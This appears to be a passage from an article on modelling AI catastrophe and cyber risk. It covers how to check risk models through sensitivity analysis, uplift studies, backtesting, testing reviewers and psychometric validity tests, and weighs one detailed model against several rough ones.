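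The models included dependence, which made them look more thorough than models that assumed independence, and buyers had less reason to ask what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. An AI company could make a similar mistake by measuring how often two filters fail together on ordinary spam, then using that figure for attacks designed to beat both.

### Partial checks for AI models

Nobody can compare a model of AI catastrophe with a record of catastrophes. The alternatives check parts of a model.

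Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see which ones matter most, as the company did when it compared possible fixes for the assistant. The workshop report also suggests using Shapley values, which divide the result among the inputs according to how much each contributes on average, and checking whether the inputs rank in the same order when different experts supply the numbers. These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong. Analysts tend to vary the numbers and keep the links fixed, but they should vary the links too. For the office assistant, changing only the links raises the chance of the full chain from 0.12% under independence to 4%.

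Controlled studies can test individual steps. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people complete a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register their models' predictions before such studies begin, so that nobody can adjust the predictions afterwards. To test a link between steps, researchers would need to have the same participants attempt several steps in sequence and record which steps each person passed.

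Backtesting, which compares a model's estimates with past events, is difficult for cyberattacks. Sources disagree widely about the damage, and AI models and attackers' methods are changing together, so it is hard to attribute a trend to either. Predictions of large changes are easier to test. One of the ransomware models by Murray and colleagues predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. They expect companies that monitor cyberattacks to notice the rise. If today's AI models have reached that level, the absence of a rise would be strong evidence against the estimate.

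A model's reviewers can also be tested. Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but the same method could show whether reviewers notice when a link is missing from a model.

In their proposal for cyber risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues adapted five tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits. The last column, added here, shows how well each test might reveal a link missing from the model.

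| Validity test | Question | Could it reveal a missing link? |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the structure match established accounts of how attacks unfold? | Yes, if those accounts include the link |
| Face | Do specialists agree that the model seems to measure what it should? | Only if one of them notices |
| Content | Does it cover the whole threshold, with no important variable missing? | Yes, if the missing variable is a common cause |
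| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures, such as simulated attacks? | Only if those attacks run through several steps |
| Predictive | Given earlier data, does it predict new incidents such as the GTG-1002 campaign? | Yes, but there are few incidents to use |

### Several rough models or one detailed one?

Workshop participants doubted that, with the data available, more detailed models would be more accurate. Extra detail can make a result look precise while making it depend on more guesses. Many preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence into a rough estimate, such as whether losses are nearer $100 million or $1 billion.

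A consensus was emerging in favour of keeping several models with different structures and comparing them, as weather and climate researchers do. Two models' estimates of yearly losses might differ tenfold, but if both rank the same three safeguards in the same order, that would be enough to choose among the safeguards. If the rankings differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

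Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share inputs. Two networks that use the same benchmark and the same simulated experts could agree because they share the same errors, just as separately written programs often fail on the same cases. Changing only the structure of the network would not expose a mistake in the shared data.

Workshop participants also concluded that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the total risk, because each model covers a few scenarios out of a very large number. An estimate for a single scenario can still be too high, for example if it treats overlapping routes as independent. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds may be enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe may need an upper bound, which current models can't reliably provide.
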